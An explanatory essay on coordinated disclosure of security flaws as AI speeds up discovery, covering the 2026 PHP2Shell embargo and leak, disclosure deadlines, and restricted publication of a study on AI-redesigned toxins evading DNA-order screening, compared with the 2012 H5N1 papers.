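In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, wrote that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", largely because different people kept finding the same flaws (GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026)). By August he was calling large numbers of fixes the new normal and attributing many of them to review by AI tools (The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*). In November he thought the worst might be over (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026)).

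There is some reason to think he is right about Linux, because an old flaw can only be found once, and after months of effort searchers may have found most of those within reach of current models. AI has also begun to do more of the repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that AI-written fixes recently outnumbered bug reports in one part of the kernel. OpenAI reports that its researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome, and that Google fixed three of them within days of their first appearing in the code. Flaws fixed that early may never reach most users.

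But Torvalds was guessing about one project, and the test version of Linux he was announcing was itself very large. Linux also has thousands of contributors and rich companies behind it, while most open-source software has far less support. OpenAI cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used projects, which found that in 94 percent of them, fewer than ten people wrote over 90 percent of the year's new code. A better model could also start the flood again, as Mythos did at Mozilla after engineers had already searched Firefox with the previous model.

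### Coordinating repairs, or needing fewer of them

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect reports of security flaws, including those found by AI, from government and industry, pick out the most urgent and coordinate repairs. It involves CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department and companies that run critical infrastructure. But it can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and at the launch officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect its data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

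Experts thought the government's promises for its AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse were overblown, but they thought it could help organizations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). If ten companies find the same flaw, a clearinghouse can send the maintainers one report instead of ten. It can do less about the shortage of people to write patches. It would also gather many unrepaired flaws in one place, and FERC's handling of its power grid study gives reason to doubt that the collection would stay secret.

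In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, which studies the security of power grids and other infrastructure, argues that faster patching can't be the whole answer. He compares the contest between attackers and defenders to a treadmill that AI keeps speeding up. He wants operators to identify the few functions that must never fail, then redesign them so that no software flaw can cause the worst outcome. For instance, a computer may control the pressure in a factory boiler. If the boiler also has a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, a hacker who takes over the computer can stop production but can't make the boiler explode.

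Redesigning equipment to include mechanical safeguards protects against flaws that nobody has found, which searching can't do. It works best for machinery, because data such as a bank's payment records has no mechanical substitute. Rebuilding an existing plant is also expensive. Steffenson says that redesign is becoming more competitive as the cost of constant defense rises, but he gives no figures, and his laboratory developed the method he recommends. His case is still persuasive for equipment that operators can rarely switch off to update. A water company may have to wait months to patch the computer that runs its pumps, but the mechanical safeguards keep working whatever flaws the next model finds.

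## Disclosing a widespread flaw: PHP in October 2026

When somebody finds a serious flaw in the software a website runs on, the owner has to install a fix or take the site down. Many owners faced that choice on 21 October 2026, when the PHP project published fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without an account. According to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), nearly 70 percent of websites needed the update, and every PHP version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws. Close to 100 companies and projects had been working in secret toward a joint release, but word of the flaws got out early.

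### A flaw with no known use

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the flaws were found. In 2024 the Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, arranged for the firm Quarkslab to do the language's first outside security audit in years. According to a mailing-list message on Openwall (2025), Quarkslab reported 17 security issues, two of them high in severity, and 10 minor observations.

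While fixing one of these issues, a developer noticed signs of a deeper problem, which turned out to be one of the two PHP2Shell flaws. Someone worked out how an attacker might exploit it in theory, but nobody found a practical way, and the team had other issues with clear consequences.

The security team did try to fix it. The developers proposed several fixes, but each had a drawback. Some would have broken existing programs or given attackers new ways to overload a server, and others would have required changes to many add-ons that the project didn't control. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a solution. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation now calls "a structural failure".

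The hesitation is understandable because the flaw was in code that nearly every request to a PHP website uses, and a bad fix could have broken sites around the world to prevent an attack that nobody could demonstrate. But the team had no deadline for deciding, and the developers' inability to exploit the flaw was only evidence of what people could do in 2024. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted by Krebs, described the necessary attack as "at the edge" of what human researchers could manage and said AI had substantially lowered the barrier.

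### Two reports on 11 August

In 2026 the project joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet, and the security firm Calif began to audit PHP on 30 July. Twelve days later, a researcher at Calif reported a way to take over a server. It had the same root cause as the problem from 2024. OpenAI independently reported that root cause on the same day. Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

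In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, says that Calif emailed him asking to meet urgently and already had a small exploit running. Months of argument about trade-offs had not settled the debate, but once the security team saw the exploit working, everyone agreed that the danger was real, and the repair became the Foundation's top security priority.

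The project had also scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. The PHP Foundation mentions that scan without connecting it to either flaw, and credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear. If Mythos had shown how to take over a server, the repair would presumably have become urgent before August, so the scan probably either missed the flaw or failed to show how serious it was. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's models were better, because Calif's specialists may have looked harder or in a different place.

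The security team was already busy. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of the team, says the team had published 15 CVEs since 1 July and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, but still had a backlog. The team used OpenAI's security tools to group reports with the same cause and check claims about their impact, but a person made every decision. The Foundation still had to put several paid developers on the August reports full time.

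### Why the fix took ten weeks

The mistake behind the flaw could occur in many parts of PHP's code, and Dusch said that missing even one instance would have meant another emergency release. The developers therefore had to find and fix every instance without breaking anything.

They also had to get the fix to users. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a ready-made version from a distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each distributor needs time to build and test its version. The team gave distributors the fix early, under an embargo, because attackers could have compared the published code with the old code and found the flaw before most users had a fix to install. The team also helped prepare fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports, and worked with Cloudflare and similar companies, which can block suspicious traffic before it reaches a website.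 OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies that the team didn't know.

Each organization that joined made a joint release more useful but also increased the risk of a leak. The organizers had planned to publish on 22 October, but the secret leaked two days earlier.

### The leak

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' two CVE identifiers began to circulate online. One source was a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, who later apologized. He says in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* that he wanted to warn people who install PHP updates on a routine schedule, and that his contact had told him there was no embargo. Other people also leaked information.

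An identifier reveals almost nothing about a flaw, but attackers learned from the leak that something serious was coming in PHP, and so where to look. Calif then revealed more by mistakenly publishing a video of its exploit working against several targets, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation said this sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

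The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. It argued it couldn't release the fix sooner because distributors were still packaging it. At 07:41 that day, more than six hours before the planned release, the software company Chainguard published its own repaired versions of PHP.

### The dispute with Chainguard

The Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties". Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the fix in advance. Once Chainguard published the fix, any attacker could study it, while users of other distributors had nothing to install.

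Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision on LinkedIn, and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out his case. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard's staff found the flaw themselves, using their own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. They received the full details the next day and helped test the fix. By Tuesday night much about the flaw was public, and Lorenc said several security companies in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in use. Disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that situation. He said he notified the group immediately and that Chainguard's versions were open to anyone, not only its customers.

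Nils Adermann, the Foundation board member who wrote its statement, replied that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. He wrote that the reports described "people probing, trying to exploit" and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc may have told a group of vendors but not the PHP team, which would make both accounts true. Barnes points out that neither man says exactly who received the message, or when.

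Barnes, who runs two news sites for PHP programmers, sides with the Foundation. He argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, because somebody is always probing. That is a good answer to the claim about exploits. Lorenc's better argument was that his own staff had found the flaw easily, so attackers who saw the leak could presumably do the same. But that was a reason to make the whole release earlier, and the Foundation had already moved it as early as it thought possible. Chainguard gave six hours of protection to people willing to switch to its versions, and exposed everyone else to more danger.

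No successful attack from those six hours has become public, so the main damage may have been to trust. The next project that has to choose which distributors to tell in advance may tell fewer of them, and more users would then have to wait for a fix after the flaw is public.

### Attempts, outages and breaches

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt is hard to interpret because many organizations already knew about the flaws. It may have come from a defender running a test, someone who had heard a rumor, or an attacker who had found the flaws independently.

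The volume grew very quickly after the announcement. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, gives figures from Cloudflare's chief executive:

| Period | Attempts seen by Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| The 10 hours before the announcement | Thousands |
| The first 45 minutes after it | Tens of thousands |
| Within 2 hours | Hundreds of thousands |
| By the next day | Millions |

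Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that day that they had not seen a single attempt succeed.

At first, precautions caused more visible disruption than attacks did. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services. InfoQ reported that website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it was installed. With an up-to-date map of which services relied on which software, they could have answered the first question in minutes. Closing a site for a day was still sensible for a bank, because nobody knew how soon a reliable exploit would appear.

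Confirmed break-ins came within days, but they were few. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers. He had deliberately made the servers easy to attack, so the results showed that exploitation was possible but not that it would work everywhere. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a breach at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

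The security firm GreyNoise had counted six successful exploitations by 29 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another firm, Dream, reported that attackers it believed to be Chinese had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of them, the attackers only left a way to return later. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government. Dream thought the attackers probably still had access to that organization's internal network.

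Mass compromise had not followed by then, mainly because an attacker had to adapt the exploit to each kind of target. The group that Dream tracked narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 that suited its exploit. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said his staff had expected attackers to move much faster. Several exploits that people boasted about on social media were useless. Dusch found that some worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP.

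The embargo probably helped as well, because many distributors and Cloudflare had protection ready when the announcement came. Nobody can say how much, because there is no comparison case in which PHP's flaws became public without warning.

Trail of Bits told others in the industry that it had an unreleased exploit that worked on standard setups, so the difficulty of exploiting the flaw may have been a matter of skill and time. The danger may last for years. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to get updates from the project. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a fix.

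### How often people find the same flaw

Every embargo is a bet against rediscovery, and in 2017 two groups of researchers tried to estimate the odds.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. They estimated that outsiders would find and publish about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and other widely used software had at least two independent finders within a year.

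The two estimates measure different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues counted repeated reports to popular projects. Many people search these projects for flaws, often for a reward, and several may find an easy one in the same week. The true rate for a difficult flaw in 2017 could have been close to either figure.

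Spread evenly over a year, these rates would give a flaw a 1 to 4 percent chance of rediscovery during the 71 days between Calif's report and the release. OpenAI reported the same root cause on the first day, and Chainguard found the flaw in one evening after a vague tip. One case can't disprove the averages, especially when it is well known because it was unusual. But both estimates date from before AI models could search code well, and there is little reason to think they still hold.

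The coincidence of 11 August suggests that the searches behind the two separate reports had something in common. Two teams that each found a flaw on a random day within a year would find it on the same day only once in 365 times, and this flaw had been in PHP for far longer than a year. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that Patch the Planet gives participants access to OpenAI's restricted security models, so Calif and OpenAI were probably running similar models over the same code in the same fortnight.

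The coincidence is therefore worrying, because anyone with a comparable model might have found the flaw that August. Yet the earliest public sign of an attempt to exploit it came 67 days after the two reports. Attackers may have lacked such models, or had them and searched other programs. Chainguard's staff found the flaw within hours of hearing that PHP had one. This supports the second explanation, because knowing which of the millions of programs to search saves most of the effort.

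### Estimating what nobody has found

Rediscovery is useful because the overlap between two searches gives an idea of how much both have missed. Suppose two proofreaders read the same book independently. The first marks 40 misprints, the second marks 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first proofreader therefore caught 12 of the second one's 30, or 40 percent. If the 40 misprints she found are also 40 percent of all those in the book, there are about 100 in total. Together the two found 58 different misprints, so about 42 remain.

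The formula is the number of finds on one list multiplied by the number on the other, divided by the number that appear on both, which gives 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The estimate depends on the searches being independent and on every misprint being about equally easy to find. Suppose both proofreaders use the same spell-checker on a book with 50 misspelled words, which the software can catch, and 150 wrong words that are correctly spelled, such as "form" for "from". Each proofreader relies on the software and finds 40 of the 50 misspellings, with 32 in common. The formula gives 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50, so they conclude that only two misprints are left, when there are 152. Their estimate is good for the misprints that the spell-checker can catch, but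 it doesn't cover the others.

Security researchers who use similar AI models have the same problem. When their lists overlap heavily, they may have found nearly every flaw, or their models may miss the same flaws. If two teams instead agree to search different halves of a program, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate how many flaws remain.

A project could get a better estimate by comparing searches that differ as much as possible, such as those by models from two companies and a person working by hand. PHP has had most of these, through Quarkslab's audit, the Mythos scan, OpenAI's tools and the work of Calif and Trail of Bits. To use the formula, somebody would need the complete findings of each search, all on the same version of the code, and would have to decide which reports described the same flaw. The PHP team already groups reports by root cause,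 so it is better placed than most to try.

### What silence and disclosure cost

How fast others are likely to find a flaw matters a great deal when deciding whether to keep it quiet. Take a flaw that will need ten weeks to fix. Once attackers know about it, they can break into 1,000 websites a week until the fix arrives. If the finder publishes immediately, attackers need a week to build an exploit and have nine weeks to use it, so they break into 9,000 sites. If the finder stays silent, the damage depends on the chance that attackers discover the flaw for themselves:

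| Chance of attackers finding it each week | Average number of sites broken into |
|---|---|
| 1% | 440 |
| 10% | 3,500 |
| 20% | 5,500 |
| 50% | 8,000 |

The estimates from 2017 imply a weekly chance below half a percent, so silence was an easy choice. Silence is still better at 20 percent, but by much less. Now suppose owners could protect half the sites with a simple change of settings before there is a fix. Immediate publication would then lead to 4,500 sites being lost, which is more than would be lost through silence at 10 percent a week but fewer than at 20 percent.

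Two days after the emergency release, the PHP team chose differently for another flaw. The Hacker News reported that on 23 October the team announced the flaw with no fix, told people to turn off one feature, and left the repair for a routine release, later scheduled for 19 November. The flaw affected only unusual setups, and owners could remove the danger themselves, so keeping it quiet for four weeks would have achieved little.

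Keeping a flaw secret is much harder to defend when nobody is working on a fix. The best-known example is EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA built for a flaw in Windows. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years to gather a great deal of intelligence, and had told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

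On 12 May, attackers used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the health service's 236 trusts, according to the National Audit Office. NotPetya, another attack that used the exploit, followed in June. The White House estimated its damage at $10 billion.

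The NSA created the danger by staying silent about a powerful exploit that it could not keep safe. Still, Microsoft had released a fix almost two months before WannaCry struck, and most victims had not installed it. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable in 2017, because owners replace old machines and eventually install updates. But the agency would have lost the intelligence it gathered with the exploit, and outsiders can't judge how valuable that was.

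The US government has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and it published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. When an agency finds or acquires an unknown flaw, representatives of several departments decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying, police work or military use. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and how valuable it is to the government. If they keep it secret, they must reconsider every year. The rules exempt some flaws, including those covered by agreements with the companies that sold them to the government.

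AI changes the answer to one of those questions, because anyone with a good model may now be able to find a flaw that only an exceptional team could have found in 2017. The government therefore has less reason to expect to remain the only one that knows about it. A yearly review also looks slow when models improve so much between reviews.

### Deadlines

Finders outside government set different disclosure deadlines. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software makers coordinate, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches other companies' products as well as Google's, allows 90 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to the makers, allows 120 days. Anthropic adopted a 90-day deadline for flaws its models find. OpenAI's policy, published in June 2025, sets no fixed date.

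| Organization | Usual time before publication | Allowance for a fix or an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner or later depending on the danger |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 more days for users to install a prompt fix; 7 days to fix a flaw already under attack |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | May grant extensions |
| Anthropic | 90 days | Usually holds back full details for 45 days after a fix |
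| OpenAI | No fixed date | May publish when it judges this to be in the public interest |

PHP took 71 days, which is too long for a 45-day deadline but within a 90-day one. A strict 45-day deadline would have forced publication on 25 September, only a week after OpenAI reported new ways to exploit the flaw and long before distributors were ready. OpenAI's flexibility did no harm here because the developers were working around the clock and everyone involved wanted a fix as soon as possible.

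A deadline matters more when the people responsible are slow or silent. In August 2026, CERT/CC published two unrepaired flaws in a video player made by Kaltura because CERT/CC had been "unable to reach Kaltura", according to The Hacker News. Publication at least let the player's users restrict access to it, and without a deadline they might never have learned that they needed to.

None of these policies would have applied to PHP in 2024, because the person who found the flaw worked on PHP, and no outsider was waiting to publish it. Only the team that knew about the flaw could set a deadline for fixing it. The PHP Foundation has since tried to make up for this. The security team is starting to decide by majority vote, and the Foundation says a serious flaw whose fix stalls would reach its leaders much sooner.

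With AI, attackers may find a flaw sooner than they used to, which favors shorter disclosure deadlines. But AI also leaves maintainers with far more flaws to repair, which favors longer ones. If an exhausted volunteer misses the deadline, disclosure only alerts attackers to a flaw that nobody has had time to fix. Lorenc said that Chainguard alone had been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. At that rate, a single deadline for every flaw makes little sense. Ten weeks of secrecy may be worthwhile for a flaw in most of the world's websites, while curl's practice of reporting minor flaws publicly from the start saves everyone work.

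Small projects often have to negotiate the publication date themselves. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's form for private reports has no field for an embargo or a publication date, so the maintainer and the finder have to agree on one. It advises maintainers to promise only what they can deliver, since meeting a two-week deadline is better than missing one set for tomorrow.

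## Restricted publication: the flaw in DNA-order screening

In 2023, a Microsoft-led research team found a weakness in the software that checks orders for custom-made DNA. The software's makers improved it quickly but could not make it catch everything, so the weakness, unlike a website flaw that has already been fixed, could still be exploited after publication. When the journal *Science* published the study in October 2025, the researchers therefore withheld the riskiest details and gave a nonprofit the job of deciding who may see them.

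### Why companies check DNA orders

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually starts by ordering the DNA that encodes it. A company can make and ship the DNA within days, but software first scans the order for anything linked to toxins or dangerous microbes, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025). Companies also check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Society relies on these checks because a harmful design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody turns it into physical material.

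Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. In 2010, competing firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on good practice, and it now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how the American government has since moved toward requiring the checks, with similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The latest American policy covers only federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, wants Congress to pass a law covering everyone else (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

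A gap in screening is more dangerous when buyers know where it is. Suppose nine of the ten shops in a town check ages before selling fireworks. A boy who knows which shop doesn't check can buy them every time. If he has to guess, he will probably choose a shop that turns him away and may call his parents. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets two goals for 2030 that follow this logic. More than 80 percent of DNA providers should screen both orders and customers, and policies and disclosures should avoid revealing which providers might let a dangerous order through.

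### Two weeks to repair, two years to publish

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, found the weakness while preparing a case study for a workshop in October 2023. He had asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that screening software would miss it. They worked only on computers and never made the toxin. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test the designs against their screening software, which missed almost all of them.

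Horvitz showed a draft to a few people he trusted, including American officials. He recalled in an October 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that a White House biosecurity adviser called the finding the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. Another official, Greg McKelvey of the National Security Council, told him he probably shouldn't distribute the paper, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

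The researchers then had to decide whom else to tell. They reasoned that they could include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the work within a few hours, since such a person was already close to the problem. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, said there was no point in putting up a door behind people already in the room. The rule suited a small field where the experts mostly know one another, but it would be risky elsewhere, because a skilled person can have bad intentions.

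| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the weakness and tell a few companies and officials |
| Within about two weeks | The main screening tools have a first fix |
| About July 2024 | The team briefs DNA companies worldwide through the consortium |
| December 2024 | The team posts a preliminary paper with many details left out |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the study |

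The first fix dealt with the one toxin in the original test. To see whether it would work more widely, the team extended the test to 72 harmful proteins and compared the screening tools before and after repair. At the 2024 briefing, DNA companies learned about the weakness and where to get the improved software at the same time, as in a well-run coordinated disclosure.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, report that the repairs greatly improved detection of the designs most likely to work like the original proteins. The Tech reported that the repaired tools caught almost all of the potentially hazardous designs, so a few still got through. Several authors worked for companies that make or use the screening tools, so they were helping to evaluate their own repairs, although Microsoft's staff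 produced the test designs. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs, caught or missed, would have been toxic.

Microsoft says companies have adopted the repairs globally but does not say how many. A DNA company outside the consortium could have missed the 2024 briefing and learned of the problem only from the preliminary paper that December.

Wittmann said the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to publish and how. PHP's developers, by contrast, spent most of their ten weeks of secrecy on the repair. The delay in publishing the DNA study probably did little harm to safety, since the main tools already had the fix. It mostly held up other scientists who could have built on the work.

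### What the paper left out

Some of the experts the team consulted thought that nobody should ever share such findings because a catastrophe could follow, while others thought that nobody could build defenses without them. Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, said that for each piece of information, the team had asked what someone might do with it and whether publishing it would make harm easier than it already was. Under this test, the team could publish a lot of information it had left out of the preliminary paper.

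*Science* published the finding, the overall results, and a description of how the team tested the software. The team sorted the rest into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had flagged, and the computer code.

The tiers follow the logic a football club might use after testing its turnstiles with a thousand forged tickets. Other clubs would benefit from knowing that some of the forgeries worked. The forged tickets themselves would help a cheat a little, and they would help him far more if they were sorted by which ones had worked. The machine that printed them would let him keep making new ones.

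Alexanian works for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the nonprofit that controls access to the three tiers. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) explains that researchers apply by stating their identity, affiliation and planned use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The process borrows from DNA companies' customer checks. According to Alexanian, IBBIS assumes that most applicants should get access and looks for reasons to refuse. Applicants without an institution can explain why, and IBBIS gives anyone it turns down its reasons, which they can dispute.

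Horvitz and his colleagues gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program "in perpetuity", modeled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. If IBBIS can't continue, another trusted organization is to take over. The arrangement also allows the material to be released once the risk has fallen. That provision matters because material can easily stay secret after the need has passed, as the slides on Eligible Receiver probably have. But Microsoft gives no date or test for releasing the DNA material, so it may stay restricted just because nobody reviews it.

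### Replication, gatekeeping and false comfort

The editors of *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Reviewers also asked for some of the sensitive details. Their request was reasonable, since readers who can't repeat a study have to take its results on trust. Horvitz told *The Tech* he wasn't surprised by the rejection, because replication by the wrong people was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid".

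Vetted access answers much of the reviewers' objection. A qualified skeptic can get the data and check the results, which no independent engineer can do for FERC's secret study of the power grid. But if she finds a mistake, the confidentiality agreement may stop her from publishing the evidence, so her readers would have to trust her as well.

Withholding too much can also make a warning less effective. Alexanian said she talked in January 2025 with scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design. They found the study much more convincing than earlier papers on the same danger because it contained data. A working exploit had similarly persuaded PHP's developers.

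Gatekeeping is a harder problem, because any vetting gives somebody power over other people's research. A student at a little-known university may have more trouble satisfying a committee than a Stanford professor. The founder of a new screening company would need the withheld data to test her product, and some of her competitors helped write the paper. IBBIS's committee, not those competitors, decides who gets access, and its promise to give reasons should discourage arbitrary refusals. IBBIS could also help by regularly publishing how many people it had refused and why, so outsiders could look for a pattern.

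Vetting also takes time. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about a separate proposal to restrict some pathogen data. A delay of a few weeks would matter much less for the screening study, since nobody needs its data to respond to an outbreak.

Alfonso Valencia, who directs life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, said in the Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025) that the fixes were effective in the cases tested but did not solve the problem completely or in general. He took the authors' decision to withhold their software as further evidence that this kind of defense is weak. His criticism is fair, because engineers prefer defenses that stay secure even when attackers know how they work, and the improved screening software has not reached that standard.

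The authors largely agreed with him. Horvitz said he didn't want to tell the world that the whole problem was solved, and Wittmann called screening one of many lines of defense that are needed. James Diggans, a coauthor who runs biosecurity at Twist, wanted the study repeated every six months because the AI tools it had used were already two years old. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a further test of four repaired screening tools, in which two did well without changes and the other two improved after an upgrade.

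The study could also cause too much alarm. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but said that getting from a design to a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*). Many of the designs might be impossible to make. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, which they could not easily have removed because testing the designs properly would have meant making toxins.

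### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The American government had faced a similar choice more than a decade earlier, when nobody had set up a way to share part of a paper. In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, reviewed two papers on whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*.

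The board wanted health officials to know the main conclusion, because it meant the virus could cause a pandemic. But in December it advised the authors and journals to leave out details that could help somebody misuse the research. It feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

The journals agreed in principle, provided the US government created a way to share the missing details (Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented more data and clarified their results. The participants recommended publication, which reportedly disappointed the board's chairman, Paul Keim. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers.

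The board met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near future. They had also seen new evidence that the results could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and they feared that withholding the results would damage cooperation with other countries.

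The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did contain information that someone could misuse directly and soon. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, since the board relied partly on unpublished data and a classified briefing. But the board had better reasons than public pressure for changing its advice, because it was judging revised papers with new information.

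The US government accepted the board's advice in April, in a statement by the director of the National Institutes of Health (Collins, 2012). At that point the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper to *Science* (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, 2012). Both papers came out within a few months.

All the board's members agreed that there was a "critical need" for a secure way to share sensitive research with people who had a legitimate use for it. The journals had asked for the same thing months before, and the government still had not provided it.

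### What an agreement before publication changes

With no way to share the missing details selectively, redacting the flu papers would have kept them from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, so the board effectively had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one. The editors of *Science* had a better option in 2025 because IBBIS was ready to handle requests when the paper came out. The authors, the journal and IBBIS had also agreed in advance on who would decide, on what grounds and for how long. In 2012, two governments, two journals and a divided committee had to act before those questions were settled.

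In its 2012 findings, the NSABB also said that researchers should deal with such risks early in their work, not when a paper is ready for publication. The Microsoft team followed this advice only in part. It kept the study confidential from the beginning but devised the access program only after reviewers objected to the missing details. If the program had already existed, the team could probably have published much sooner. Wittmann hopes other researchers can now avoid that delay.

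The same arrangement might not have worked for the flu papers. Few people develop screening software, so a committee can vet each of them. But laboratories in many countries watch for new flu strains, and any that received the details could have leaked them, as happened with the PHP flaws. The 2025 arrangement also depended on authors who wanted to withhold information. Kawaoka thought that scientists should share his results, and a nonprofit can't stop an author from publishing a paper in full.

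### Whether others have adopted the arrangement

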